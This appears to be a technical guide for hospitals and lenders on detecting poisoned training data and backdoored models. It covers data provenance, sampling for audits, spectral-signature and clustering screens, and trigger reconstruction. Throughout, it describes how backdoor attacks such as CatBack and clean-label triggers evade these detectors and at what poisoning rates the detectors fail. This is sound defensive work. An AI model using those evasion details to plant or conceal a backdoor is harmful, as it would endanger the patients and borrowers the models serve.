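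A technician or physician can also sign an image when approving it for use. DICOM (2026) describes this signature as a way to verify that the pixels haven't changed since that person saw them. The signature covers the image and any annotations. However, the diagnosis is often in a separate report, and if that report is unsigned, a training label taken from it has no protection. Neither signature protects against a metal marker taped beside the patient, because the marker is already in the scan when it is signed.

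A builder can't expect to receive signed scans. An expert interviewed for *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, an undated Diagnostic Imaging article, said most of DICOM's security features were unusable because manufacturers had not implemented them. A hospital with older machines can install a small gateway computer that signs each scan on its way to the archive, but someone could still alter the scan before it reaches the gateway.

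DICOM's rules for digital signatures are also out of date. They still allow the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, despite a note in the standard that MD5's inventors advise against using it. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues revised in March 2026, proposes newer hash functions, signature methods and certificates. It leaves open how to add quantum-resistant signatures, which the NSA already recommends for training data.

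The biggest gap in the protection signatures give appears when a hospital shares scans for research, because software that removes patients' identities also has to remove the signatures, which contain the signer's certificate. DICOM (2026) notes that the software could verify the old signature and sign the new file with its own certificate, but the standard does not require this. A builder can require it in the contract. The new signature would then show that the organisation removing the identities had started from an intact scan, if the builder trusts that organisation to have checked the old signature.

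### Documentation that comes with a dataset

A datasheet describes why someone created a dataset, how they collected and labelled the records, what they changed and who maintains it. A data statement serves a similar purpose. Either can supply most of what the first two intake steps require, but a datasheet is only as reliable as its author. A vague answer such as "collected from several hospitals" does not identify anyone the builder can contact.

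Software can check a dataset's metadata if it is machine-readable. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, columns and licence, and can include a hash for each file so that software can reject files that have changed. Software can also reject a dataset whose collector field is empty, but it can't verify that a completed field is accurate. The NSA recommends checking that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and warns that an attacker might alter the metadata too.

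A software bill of materials lists the components of a software product. On May 12, 2026, the G7 (2026) published minimum contents for a version covering AI systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the information falls into seven groups, one of which describes datasets, including their provenance and sensitivity. The minimum contents also include hash values. A hospital buying a finished model could use this information to find out which datasets went into it and search for known problems with them, although a list of datasets gives no information about individual rows.

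An industry standard for provenance is at an earlier stage. The Data & Trust Alliance, whose members include American Express, Mastercard, Humana and Pfizer (CDP Institute, *New Data Provenance Standards Launched*), wrote the first version and then passed the work to the standards body OASIS (OASIS, 2025). OASIS's *Call for Participation* set the goal of recording provenance for individual tables and columns, which would suit a lender whose table combines columns from several suppliers. The first OASIS version was still a draft open for comment in May 2026 (OASIS, 2026).

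There is little evidence on how often suppliers of clinical and financial data provide such documents or how complete they are. The G7 and OASIS texts are too recent for adoption figures to be informative, and the NSA guidance doesn't measure how many organisations follow its recommendations. The clearest evidence is the two undocumented health tables that Gibson and colleagues examined. Two tables are too few to estimate how many public datasets lack documentation, but their wide use shows that a builder can't assume someone else has checked a dataset.

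The NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. This is a weak assurance because an honest supplier who never looked for a backdoor could still sign it. A contractual right to compare records with their sources protects the buyer better.

### How many records to compare with their sources

Suppose a share $p$ of the records is poisoned and a reviewer recognises every poisoned record in the sample. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen records include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

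$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

A reviewer who recognises only a share $r$ of the poisoned records needs about $3/(pr)$.

| Poisoning rate | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.025% | 12,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The last row matches the hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, with 250 poisoned images in a million. At five minutes per image, checking 12,000 images would take 1,000 hours. Checking a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, but finding no poisoned images in it would show only, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the dataset is poisoned. In a collection of a million images, that could still mean nearly 10,000 poisoned ones.

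If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records, the number of rows to check grows with the dataset. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 250 poisoned records, the builder must check about 1.2% of the rows, which is 600 in a table of 50,000 and 12,000 in a table of a million. Sampling each contributor separately does not reduce the total. In the earlier example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, the builder would need about 240 records from each hospital, or 12,000 altogether. But the hospitals can share the work, and a builder who distrusts one new partner can start with 240 records from that partner.

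Sampling by label can save a lot of time, depending on what the attacker wants. Suppose 5% of the million images are labeled "pneumonia". If the attacker wants false alarms, all 250 poisoned images are among those 50,000, and about 600 checks are enough. If the attacker wants the model to miss pneumonia, which is more dangerous, the poisoned images are among the other 950,000, and the builder needs about 11,400 checks.

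All these figures depend on what the comparison can reveal. It works well when someone has changed a label or value after collection, because the record will no longer match the payment ledger or original report. It fails when the source itself contains the trigger, as when the fraud ring puts one on genuine loan applications and then repays the loans. Then $r$ is zero, and no sample is large enough to detect the poisoning.

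### When privacy rules prevent tracing

Comparing a record with its source requires a link to a real person, and suppliers usually remove that link before sharing data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this is why the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, make poisoning harder to detect. Both laws allow some processing for health-care operations and security, but most institutions avoid searching for anomalies across many identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. Abtahi and colleagues consider these practical hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers, but note that this is their interpretation and not legal advice.

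The simplest solution is to compare the shared data with the identifiable records at the hospital, where those records already are. The hospital signs a Merkle root for the version it is sharing, and the builder then chooses row numbers at random. Someone at the hospital retrieves the originals, compares them with the shared rows and reports only the number and type of mismatches, so the builder never sees a name. This person should not be the one who prepared the export, who might have altered it. An outside auditor working at the hospital would be better still.

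To trace a shared row to its original, the hospital must keep a protected list linking the two. For images, DICOM also lets software encrypt the identifying details it removes and store them inside the shared file, where only someone with the right key can recover them. These details can include the original image's identifier, which the hospital can use to find the scan in its archive. According to the DICOM standard, encryption that is adequate today may not protect a file that stays in an archive for decades.

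Replacing a patient's name or date of birth with an ordinary hash is unsafe. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone can hash them all and look for the match. The same weakness affects a Merkle tree built from short rows if the supplier publishes the individual hashes. Adding a long random number to each row before hashing prevents such guessing if the supplier keeps the number secret until someone needs to verify the row.

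Model builders can often trace records to a site or machine without identifying a patient. DICOM's de-identification rules include options for keeping institution and device details, which let a builder count each site's contribution and check whether an odd mark in the images comes from a single scanner. But keeping more details makes it easier to re-identify patients, especially those from a small clinic or with a rare disease.

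If the supplier has destroyed every link between the records and their sources, nobody can compare the two. A radiologist can still reread a sample of the scans, which may reveal false diagnoses but not clean-label poisoning. A lender can't check purchased loan records this way, because the other values in a row don't show whether the borrower repaid. The lender might find some of its own customers in the table and check those rows, but they are not a random sample. If an attacker invented borrowers, the poisoned rows would be among those the lender can't match.

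### Accepting, quarantining or refusing the data

Real datasets contain mistakes, so a few mismatches are not a reason to refuse one. The pattern of the mismatches matters more than their number. Clerical errors usually occur in both directions and at many sites. If a lender finds six wrong labels and all six mark defaulted loans as repaid, the chance of random errors doing this is 1 in 64, assuming that both directions are equally likely. If the six also come from one branch or one week, the lender should examine every record from that branch or week before going further.

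Quarantine is appropriate when a dataset raises a doubt that someone can resolve, such as a gap in its recorded history or a hash that doesn't match. The copy should be read-only and stored where training software can't reach it. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data at all, which makes sense for the training database, but investigators will need a copy as evidence. Each quarantined dataset should have a named person responsible for it and a deadline, so that a busy team doesn't eventually start using it without anyone having approved it.

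If nobody can establish who collected the data, the builder should refuse it for any model that will affect patients or borrowers. The dataset can still be useful for teaching or testing software, but the builder should keep it out of the trusted set and the final test data, because a false label there would distort the checks that depend on those data. Wide use of a dataset doesn't establish its origin. The NSA suggests that developers using web data might trust an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but this works only if the sites obtained the pair independently. The studies built on the two health tables don't meet that condition, because they all used the same uploads.

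A hospital may feel that it has to accept data of unknown origin, for example when the only sizeable collection of a rare disease comes from an anonymous source. It can train the model with and without that collection and compare the results on its own verified cases. If the gain is small, the hospital loses little by refusing the data. If the gain is large, the hospital can use the measurement to justify paying for the collection of new cases.

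After accepting a dataset, the builder signs that version and treats every later update as a new delivery. The Merkle tree greatly reduces the checking each update needs, because it identifies the rows that have changed. Suppose an update to a table of a million rows adds or alters 10,000, and 250 of those are poisoned. The poisoning rate is 0.025% across the table but 2.5% among the changed rows, so a 95% chance of finding a poisoned row takes about 120 comparisons among the changed rows, instead of about 12,000 across the whole table.

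## Screening the records for poison

A valid signature can't rule out poisoning that happened before signing, so the builder still has to screen the records. It makes sense to sort and count them first, which takes a few hours and can catch the cruder triggers, before training a trial model and examining how it processes each record.

### Sorting and counting

Range checks compare the values in every column with those that the application form or measuring device can produce. The limits have to come from the form or device, not the data, because a poisoned row may set the column's maximum.

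To find conflicting labels, the builder hashes each row without its label and sorts the hashes, which puts identical rows with different labels next to each other. If an attacker copied genuine rows and changed three columns, the builder can repeat the search, leaving out each set of three columns in turn. This takes 1,140 passes for a 20-column table. For a tabular foundation model, the builder should also compare the context rows with each new application, since a false copy of that application may have no duplicate among the context rows.

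The builder can sort patterns of missing values in the same way. The intensive-care records described earlier have 816 cells each, so two patients with many measurements are very unlikely to have the same gaps, and a few dozen records with identical gaps would stand out. A loan form with ten optional boxes has only 1,024 possible patterns, and many honest applicants will share the same one, so the builder has to check whether the outcomes for a pattern are suspiciously uniform.

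The same question applies to rare combinations of values. Suppose borrowers repaid 90% of the loans in a table. If a combination has no connection with repayment, the chance that all $k$ loans with that combination carry the label "repaid" is $0.9^k$. The 20-column table in the earlier example has 1.14 million three-column combinations of values. If each had $k$ rows, the expected number of uniform groups would fall below 0.05 only when

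$$1.14\times10^{6}\times0.9^{k}<0.05,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\geq161$$

Only 10% of loans carry the label "default", so an attacker who wanted that label would stand out with eight rows. If the attacker wants "repaid", the builder can improve the test by comparing the labels with the predictions of a simple scorecard built on another supplier's data. Dirty-label rows look like defaulters, so the scorecard might give each a 60% chance of repayment. Using 0.6 in the test instead of the overall repayment rate of 0.9 reduces the number of rows needed for detection from 161 to 34. The comparison also avoids flagging groups of genuinely reliable borrowers.

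The search suits triggers that put the same rare combination into every poisoned row, but not CatBack.

For scans, the builder can count small blocks of pixels that appear identically in the same place across images, and check whether nearly all the images containing them have the same label. This can find a fixed patch if compression hasn't altered its pixels, but it won't find a faint change across the whole image or a metal marker whose position varies between scans.

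Comparing label counts across suppliers helps detect an attacker who changes existing labels. Suppose a hospital contributes 20,000 X-rays, of which about 1,000 should show pneumonia. Random variation would normally change that count by about 31. If someone relabels 250 pneumonia images as normal, the count drops by about eight times the normal variation. Hospitals treat different patients, however, so the best comparison is often with the same hospital's earlier years. An attacker who instead adds 250 new images labelled "no pneumonia" hardly changes the proportion of pneumonia labels.

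### General outlier detectors

Many fraud teams already use software that searches for unusual rows without labelled examples. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits a table at random values in random columns and flags rows that end up alone after only a few splits. DBSCAN groups rows that have enough close neighbours and labels the rest as noise.

Tajalli and colleagues ran both on tables poisoned with CatBack at a 2% rate.

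| Table and method | Poisoned rows found | Clean rows flagged | Poisoned share of flagged rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 | 0% |
| Census, DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 | 0.7% |
| Forest cover, Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 | 0% |
| Forest cover, DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 | 3.3% |

Picking rows at random would give a poisoned share of 2%. Isolation Forest did worse than that on both tables, and so did DBSCAN on the census data. This is probably because CatBack favours common values, which can make its rows look more ordinary than genuine ones. A clean result from an outlier detector is therefore not evidence that a table is safe.

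DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean rows in the census table, which suggests that its distance setting was a poor fit. The result is therefore not a fair test of the method at its best. A better setting would reduce the false alarms, but poisoned rows with ordinary values still wouldn't stand out.

### Looking inside a trial model

A neural network processes a record in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. The activations in the last layers summarise the information the model uses to predict the label.

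*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains why activations can reveal poisoned records. The model gives a poisoned record the same prediction as a genuine member of the target class, but it responds to the trigger in the poisoned record and to the usual features of the class in the genuine one. The activations reflect this difference.

The builder trains a trial model on the suspect data, passes every training record through it, and examines the activations one class at a time. Poisoned records are in the target class because they carry its label. This approach requires the training records, so someone who receives only a finished model can't use it.

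Spectral signatures, introduced by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for the direction in which a class varies most. Let $r_i$ be the list of activations for record $i$ and $\bar r$ the average over its class. The method subtracts the average from every record and finds the direction $v$ along which the centred records are most spread out. Each record's score is

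$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A high score means the record lies far from the average in that direction. The example below has four clean records and one poisoned record, each with two activations. The average is (3, 2).

| Record | Activations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean 2 | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean 3 | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
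| Clean 4 | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | **16** |

The squared values in the first activation add up to 22 and those in the second to 2, so $v$ points along the first. The poisoned record has by far the highest score. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of poisoned records that the builder expects in a class, the method removes the highest-scoring fraction $1.5\varepsilon$ of records from every class and then retrains. It therefore also discards records from classes that contain no poison.

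Activation clustering divides each class into two groups with an algorithm called k-means, usually after reducing the activations to a few dimensions. K-means chooses the groups to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\lVert r_i-\mu_{g(i)}\rVert^{2}$$

where $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the centre of the group that contains record $i$. In the example, the four clean records form one group around (2, 2) and the poisoned record forms the other. The total squared distance falls from 24 with a single group to 4 with two.

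*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The builder therefore needs a rule to decide when a group is suspicious. One rule flags the smaller group if it makes up less than a set share of the class. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer records are to their own group than to the other.

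### When the share of poison is too small or too large

Spectral signatures depend on the poisoned records setting the main direction of variation. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the actual poisoned share of a class, and let the averages of its clean and poisoned records lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. The analysis by Tran and colleagues shows that the gap between the averages adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them. If clean records naturally vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ in some other direction, the poison roughly needs

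$$\Delta>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

to become the main direction. For 250 poisoned records in a class of a million, $\Delta$ must exceed $63\sigma$. If all 250 came from one hospital that supplied 20,000 records in that class, $9\sigma$ would be enough when the builder analyses that hospital's records alone. Screening each supplier separately therefore makes the method far more sensitive, though it also means more results to review.

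The method also fails when poisoned records make up half the class. In the example, replacing the single poisoned record with four at (7, 2) moves the centre halfway between the two groups. The poisoned records then score 6.25 each, while the clean ones score between 2.25 and 12.25. A large number of poisoned records can therefore be harder to find this way than a few.

### Results on tables

Pleiter and colleagues applied spectral signatures to TabNet, using the 64 numbers that enter its final layer. Poisoned rows were clearly separate from clean ones in most of their tests. The separation was smaller but still visible for the rare combination on forest cover. On HIGGS, where the rare combination had influenced the predictions of even a clean model, poisoned rows overlapped with clean ones.

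The researchers could see the separation more easily than a defender would, because they had marked the poisoned rows in their charts. A lender would see only unmarked bars and have to decide whether a bump at one end came from poisoned rows or from an unusual type of borrower.

They then redesigned the rare combination to evade the defence, and the check mostly failed. The poisoned rows in the forest-cover data still stood apart, but a class without any poison produced a similar chart, so a defender might have blamed the wrong class.

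Tajalli and colleagues tested spectral signatures against CatBack and gave the detector the true poisoning rate, which they considered the worst case for the attacker. The detector still failed in more than three quarters of the cases. It mostly worked on Bank Marketing, their smallest table. On the other tables, scores in clean classes often looked like those in the target class, so removing the highest-scoring records discarded good data without removing the backdoor.

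Many lenders use boosted trees, which have no layers of activations to inspect. A lender could train a neural network on the same table just for screening, since triggers often work on both kinds of model. But screening can reveal a backdoor only if this network has learned it, and the lender can't measure the network's attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

### Results on images

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection of everyday photographs. In their main results, removing the images with the highest scores left at most 24 poisoned images in all but one run, where 57 remained. After retraining, the attack succeeded about as often as on a clean model. The triggers were small visible marks, and they did not test an attacker who expected the defence.

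*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with no visible trigger or false label, and the method did much worse. Each test had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers even gave the detector the class to search. The method marked 135 images, and in most tests none of those were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have found about 17 poisoned images.

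The most relevant medical test is in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026), a single-author preprint from September. Tamang used 4,708 small chest X-rays and the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. On the X-rays, it caused the model to classify pneumonia cases as normal. Tamang repeated every setting, including controls without poison, with five random starting points, for 40 runs in total.

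The clustering rule flagged the smaller group in a class only if that group made up at most 35% of the class. A combined score gave equal weight to this flag and to each image's spectral rank within its class. Tamang evaluated the spectral and combined scores with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one.

On the X-rays, the combined score was at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.97 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.96 at 5%, but fell to 0.545 at 10%, barely better than guessing. At that rate, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged no images in any of the five runs.

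### Testing the explanation for the failure

Tamang suggests that the 35% cutoff caused the clustering failure. If the target class originally makes up a share $q$ of the data, and the attacker moves a share $p$ into it from other classes, the poisoned share of the target class becomes

$$\varepsilon=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

Each CIFAR-10 class is 10% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, poisoned images make up half of the target class. The "normal" X-rays were 25.8% of their collection, so at the same rate, poisoned images make up only 28% of that class. The table compares all six settings.

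| Images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Poison found by clustering | Spectral AUROC, all classes | Spectral AUROC, target class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
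| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

The clustering results fit the explanation. Detection was 96% when the poisoned share was 33%, just under the cutoff, and zero when it was 50%. These results don't prove the explanation, because Tamang did not inspect the groups that k-means formed. A run on CIFAR-10 at a 7% poisoning rate would be a stronger test. The poisoned share would be 41%, so the rule should flag nothing even if k-means separates the images perfectly.

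Raising the cutoff to 50% would not solve the problem. The smaller of two groups never exceeds half the class, so the rule would then flag part of every class, poisoned or not.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the failure follows from how the method calculates its scores. When half the images in a class are poisoned, the centre lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, so both get similar scores. The theory by Tran and colleagues therefore requires that less than half the class be poisoned. Their experiments stayed well below that limit because their "10%" meant adding 500 images to a class of 5,000, whereas Tamang's meant adding 5,000.

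The last column of the table is a calculation from Tamang's figures. Tamang ranks images within each class and then pools the classes, so the most unusual clean image in another class ranks as high as the most suspicious poisoned one. If $a$ is the AUROC within the target class, the pooled figure is

$$\frac{q\,a+(1-p-q)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+(1-\varepsilon)\,a\right)}{1-p}$$

Solving for $a$ shows that spectral signatures separated the poisoned X-rays almost perfectly at all three rates. Most of the apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes from pooling. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, though, the method nearly failed even within the target class.

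The same kind of arithmetic explains why requiring both methods to agree missed many poisoned images. In one X-ray run with 5% of the images poisoned, clustering found all 235 of them, but only 145 were flagged by both methods. The spectral test could flag only the top 10% of each class, and the poisoned images made up 16% of theirs.

The cutoff matters most for rare diseases. It corresponds to a poisoning rate of about $0.54q$, so for a disease in 2% of images, an attacker seeking false alarms would exceed it by poisoning only 1.1% of the collection. However, the disease would then appear in 3.1% of images, and a simple comparison between suppliers could reveal the increase.

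The near-perfect X-ray results are encouraging, but they come from an easy case. The images were 28 pixels wide, the patch was always bright and in the same place, and the network was small and built for the study. Tamang didn't test frequency triggers or an attacker who adapts to the defence. A hospital should try the method on its own full-size scans before relying on it.

### Why most flagged records are harmless

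Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 records are poisoned, and a check detects 95% of poisoned records while flagging 3% of clean ones. It flags 95 poisoned records and 2,997 clean ones. The share of flagged records that are poisoned, called precision, is

$$\frac{95}{95+2{,}997}\approx3.1\%$$

For half the flagged records to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1%. A rate of 3% is realistic. In Tamang's controls without poison, clustering flagged 1,731 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three. It flagged no clean X-rays in any run.

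A long list of flagged records is not evidence of an attack. The builder can shorten the list by training the model five times and keeping a record on the list only if at least three runs flag it. This rule removes all of Tamang's false alarms on clean photographs, because only two runs produced any.

The list is still useful for choosing which records to compare with their sources. At this poisoning rate, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, as calculated earlier. Checking about 100 of the flagged records gives the same chance. At five minutes per record, that cuts the work from 250 hours to about eight.

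Deleting every flagged record is quicker, and the five poisoned records that remain may be too few for the backdoor to work. But the 2,997 clean records deleted with the poison are unlikely to be a random selection. They may come from patients with unusual anatomy or borrowers with irregular incomes, whose outcomes the model already has trouble predicting. A builder who deletes them should compare the model's results for such groups before and after the deletion.

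### What a defender has to assume

Better software can't eliminate false alarms. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify other subjects as cats when a hat appeared. Every poisoned picture was still a plausible picture of a cat, so nothing in the data alone distinguished the attack from an unusual set of photographs.

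A pattern can act as a trigger even if nobody planted it. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph, for example, could make a model predict "tennis ball" instead of the main subject. A detector that removed every pattern with this kind of influence would delete genuine images of tennis balls.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers searched normally trained models for patterns that behaved like triggers, then used activation clustering to try to detect images containing them. The method couldn't separate clean sets from sets that included triggered images because their silhouette scores overlapped too much.

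Every screening method therefore assumes something about the attack or the clean data.

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records have different activations | The attacker anticipates the check, or the trigger is subtle |
| The trigger is small | The trigger is a large but natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records do not help the model predict clean ones | Their labels are correct, as in some clean-label attacks |
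| Useful patterns in clean data appear in more records than an attacker can alter | A rare disease appears in only a few records |
| The trigger has a stronger effect on the model than any other pattern | So many records are poisoned that adding one more changes nothing |

The last assumption is the one that *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on records with some pattern when the training set contains $k$ such records. The pattern's strength is the gain from adding one more:

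$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

The researchers estimated these effects by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of images (20% in one experiment) most strongly linked to a dominant pattern. Across eight attacks, retraining on the remaining images raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two to three points.

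Activation clustering barely changed the results of the four dirty-label attacks. Spectral signatures largely undid one of those attacks and helped against all four clean-label attacks. However, Tamang's clustering found over 90% of the poison on the same photographs at similar poisoning rates, so success also depends on details such as the trigger, the network and the layer the builder examines.

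The method based on strength takes a lot of computing time. At one minute per model, 100,000 models would occupy a single machine for 69 days. The method also failed at first on one attack with a 5% poisoning rate, because training on half of the data still included more poison than the model needed to learn the trigger. Training on 30% instead solved the problem. The researchers could detect the failure because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would not have that information.

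A lender or hospital can often use its own data map to make better assumptions about which columns an attacker could alter. If a borrower can influence only eight of 20 columns, a search for triggers that outsiders could use needs to cover 56 sets of three columns instead of 1,140, which reduces chance findings about twentyfold. The eight-column limit doesn't apply to an employee who can edit the application before the model reads it.

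With a trusted set, the builder can also assume that a pattern common in a supplier's records should occur in verified ones. If a pattern appears in 0.5% of the supplier's rows, a trusted set of 2,000 similar records should contain about ten examples, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 23,000. A real difference between the two populations could also explain the absence, so the builder should ask the supplier about it before blaming an attacker.

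The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the builder's checks is much harder to justify, because the standard methods are public and an employee who can alter records may also have seen the screening reports. The builder can at least keep the trusted set and the exact thresholds from anyone who supplies or edits data.

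## Inspecting and repairing the trained model

Screening can miss poisoned records, and a buyer who receives only a finished model has no records to screen. In both cases, the model itself can still be examined. The best-tested method works backwards from the model's predictions to find a trigger. It has worked well on many image models, but its standard test can't flag a backdoor when there are only two classes, such as default and no default. Repair is even less reliable, because the same procedure has removed some backdoors from tabular models and left others almost intact.

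### Working backwards to a trigger

Weight analysis is one of two ways a buyer who has the model's parameters but not its training data can look for a backdoor. It compares statistics of the parameters with those of other models and needs no inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It reports that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when a reference set of similar models is available, which a lender buying a single model will rarely have.

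Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some ordinary inputs, such as a hospital's own verified scans. The builder takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign nearly every input to that class. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, describes the change with a mask $z$ and a pattern $u$. Where the mask is 0, a pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it:

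$$\hat{x}=(1-z)\odot x+z\odot u$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication happens pixel by pixel. For a candidate target class $t$ and a set $X$ of ordinary images, the method then looks for

$$\min_{z,u}\;\sum_{x\in X}L\big(F(\hat{x}),t\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}z_j$$

The first sum falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The second sum is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one. The software adjusts $z$ and $u$ in small steps without changing the model's parameters. The mask would have to cover much of the lungs to make a clean model classify every pneumonia scan as normal, but in a backdoored model a patch about the size of the trigger can be enough.

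This gives one mask size $s_t$ per class, and a backdoor should make the target class's mask unusually small. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual it is by comparing its distance from the median with the typical distance, called the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{score}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. A small mask with a score above 2 is flagged as suspicious. In the invented example below, a skin-lesion classifier has seven classes, the median mask size is 470 pixels and the MAD is 50.

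| Class | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 70 | 0.9 |
| B | 440 | 30 | 0.4 |
| C | 470 | 0 | 0.0 |
| D | 500 | 30 | 0.4 |
| E | 520 | 50 | 0.7 |
| F | 550 | 80 | 1.1 |
| G | 90 | 380 | **5.1** |

The score can't flag a backdoor in a model with only two classes, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has pneumonia. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each class therefore scores $1/1.4826\approx0.67$, below the threshold of 2, however much the mask sizes differ.

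The search still works with two classes, so the buyer can judge the mask sizes another way. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes K-Arm, a later method, as better than most earlier ones. K-Arm flags a model when the smallest trigger it finds is below a fixed size. The best way to choose that size is to run the same search on clean models built for the same task. A hospital could train a few small classifiers on its own verified scans for this purpose.

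### Searching for triggers in a table

In a table, the mask selects columns instead of pixels. The software can't adjust categories in small steps, and changing one influential column can alter most predictions even without a backdoor. Pleiter and colleagues therefore tried every possible value of a column on the whole test set, including values slightly outside its range, and recorded which classes the model predicted.

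With a trigger planted in the elevation column of the forest-cover data, the backdoored model predicted the target class at the trigger value. But it also assigned every row to an unrelated class when elevation was near 500, and high elevations pushed even a clean model towards a single class. A defender who didn't know the target class would have found several equally convincing candidate triggers. The false candidates disappeared when the trigger was in the less important slope column.

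Two-column triggers were harder to find because changing only one of the columns did not always activate the backdoor fully. In a clean loan model, setting only the risk grade column to a particular value pushed more than 90% of predictions into one class. A search that prefers small changes would report the risk grade and miss the real trigger.

For a modest table, false triggers are a bigger obstacle than computing time. Cutting 20 columns into ten bands each gives 1.14 million three-column combinations, as calculated earlier. Testing each on 1,000 rows takes 1.14 billion predictions, or about three hours at 100,000 predictions a second. A lender can reduce the false triggers by searching only the columns an applicant controls and running the same search on a second model trained on other data. A combination that changes only one model's predictions deserves a closer look. This search would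 still miss CatBack, which shifts each row's own values, and nobody could try every pattern of missing values in an intensive-care record with 816 cells.

Tajalli and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to tables and ran it on CatBack models built with three kinds of neural network on five datasets. Every score stayed below 2, which they describe as a complete failure of the method. However, four of the five datasets have only two classes, for which the formula gives a score of about 0.67. Of the 12 backdoored models trained on those four, 11 scored between 0.66 and 0.68, and the twelfth scored 0.37. Clean models also scored about 0.67.

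Only the forest-cover data, with seven classes, provide a real test.

| Network | Score, backdoored model | Score, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| SAINT | 1.52 | 0.67 |
| TabNet | 0.005 | 1.91 |

Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors, and a clean model came closest to being flagged. The published scores come from three models on one dataset, so they provide very little evidence of how well trigger reconstruction would work on a loan table if the builder judged the masks differently.

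### What TrojAI found

TrojAI is the largest test of these methods among the sources on model inspection. In each round, the organisers trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and ran the competing teams' detectors on models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. The table gives the best result from each round, measured by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one.

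| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUROC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
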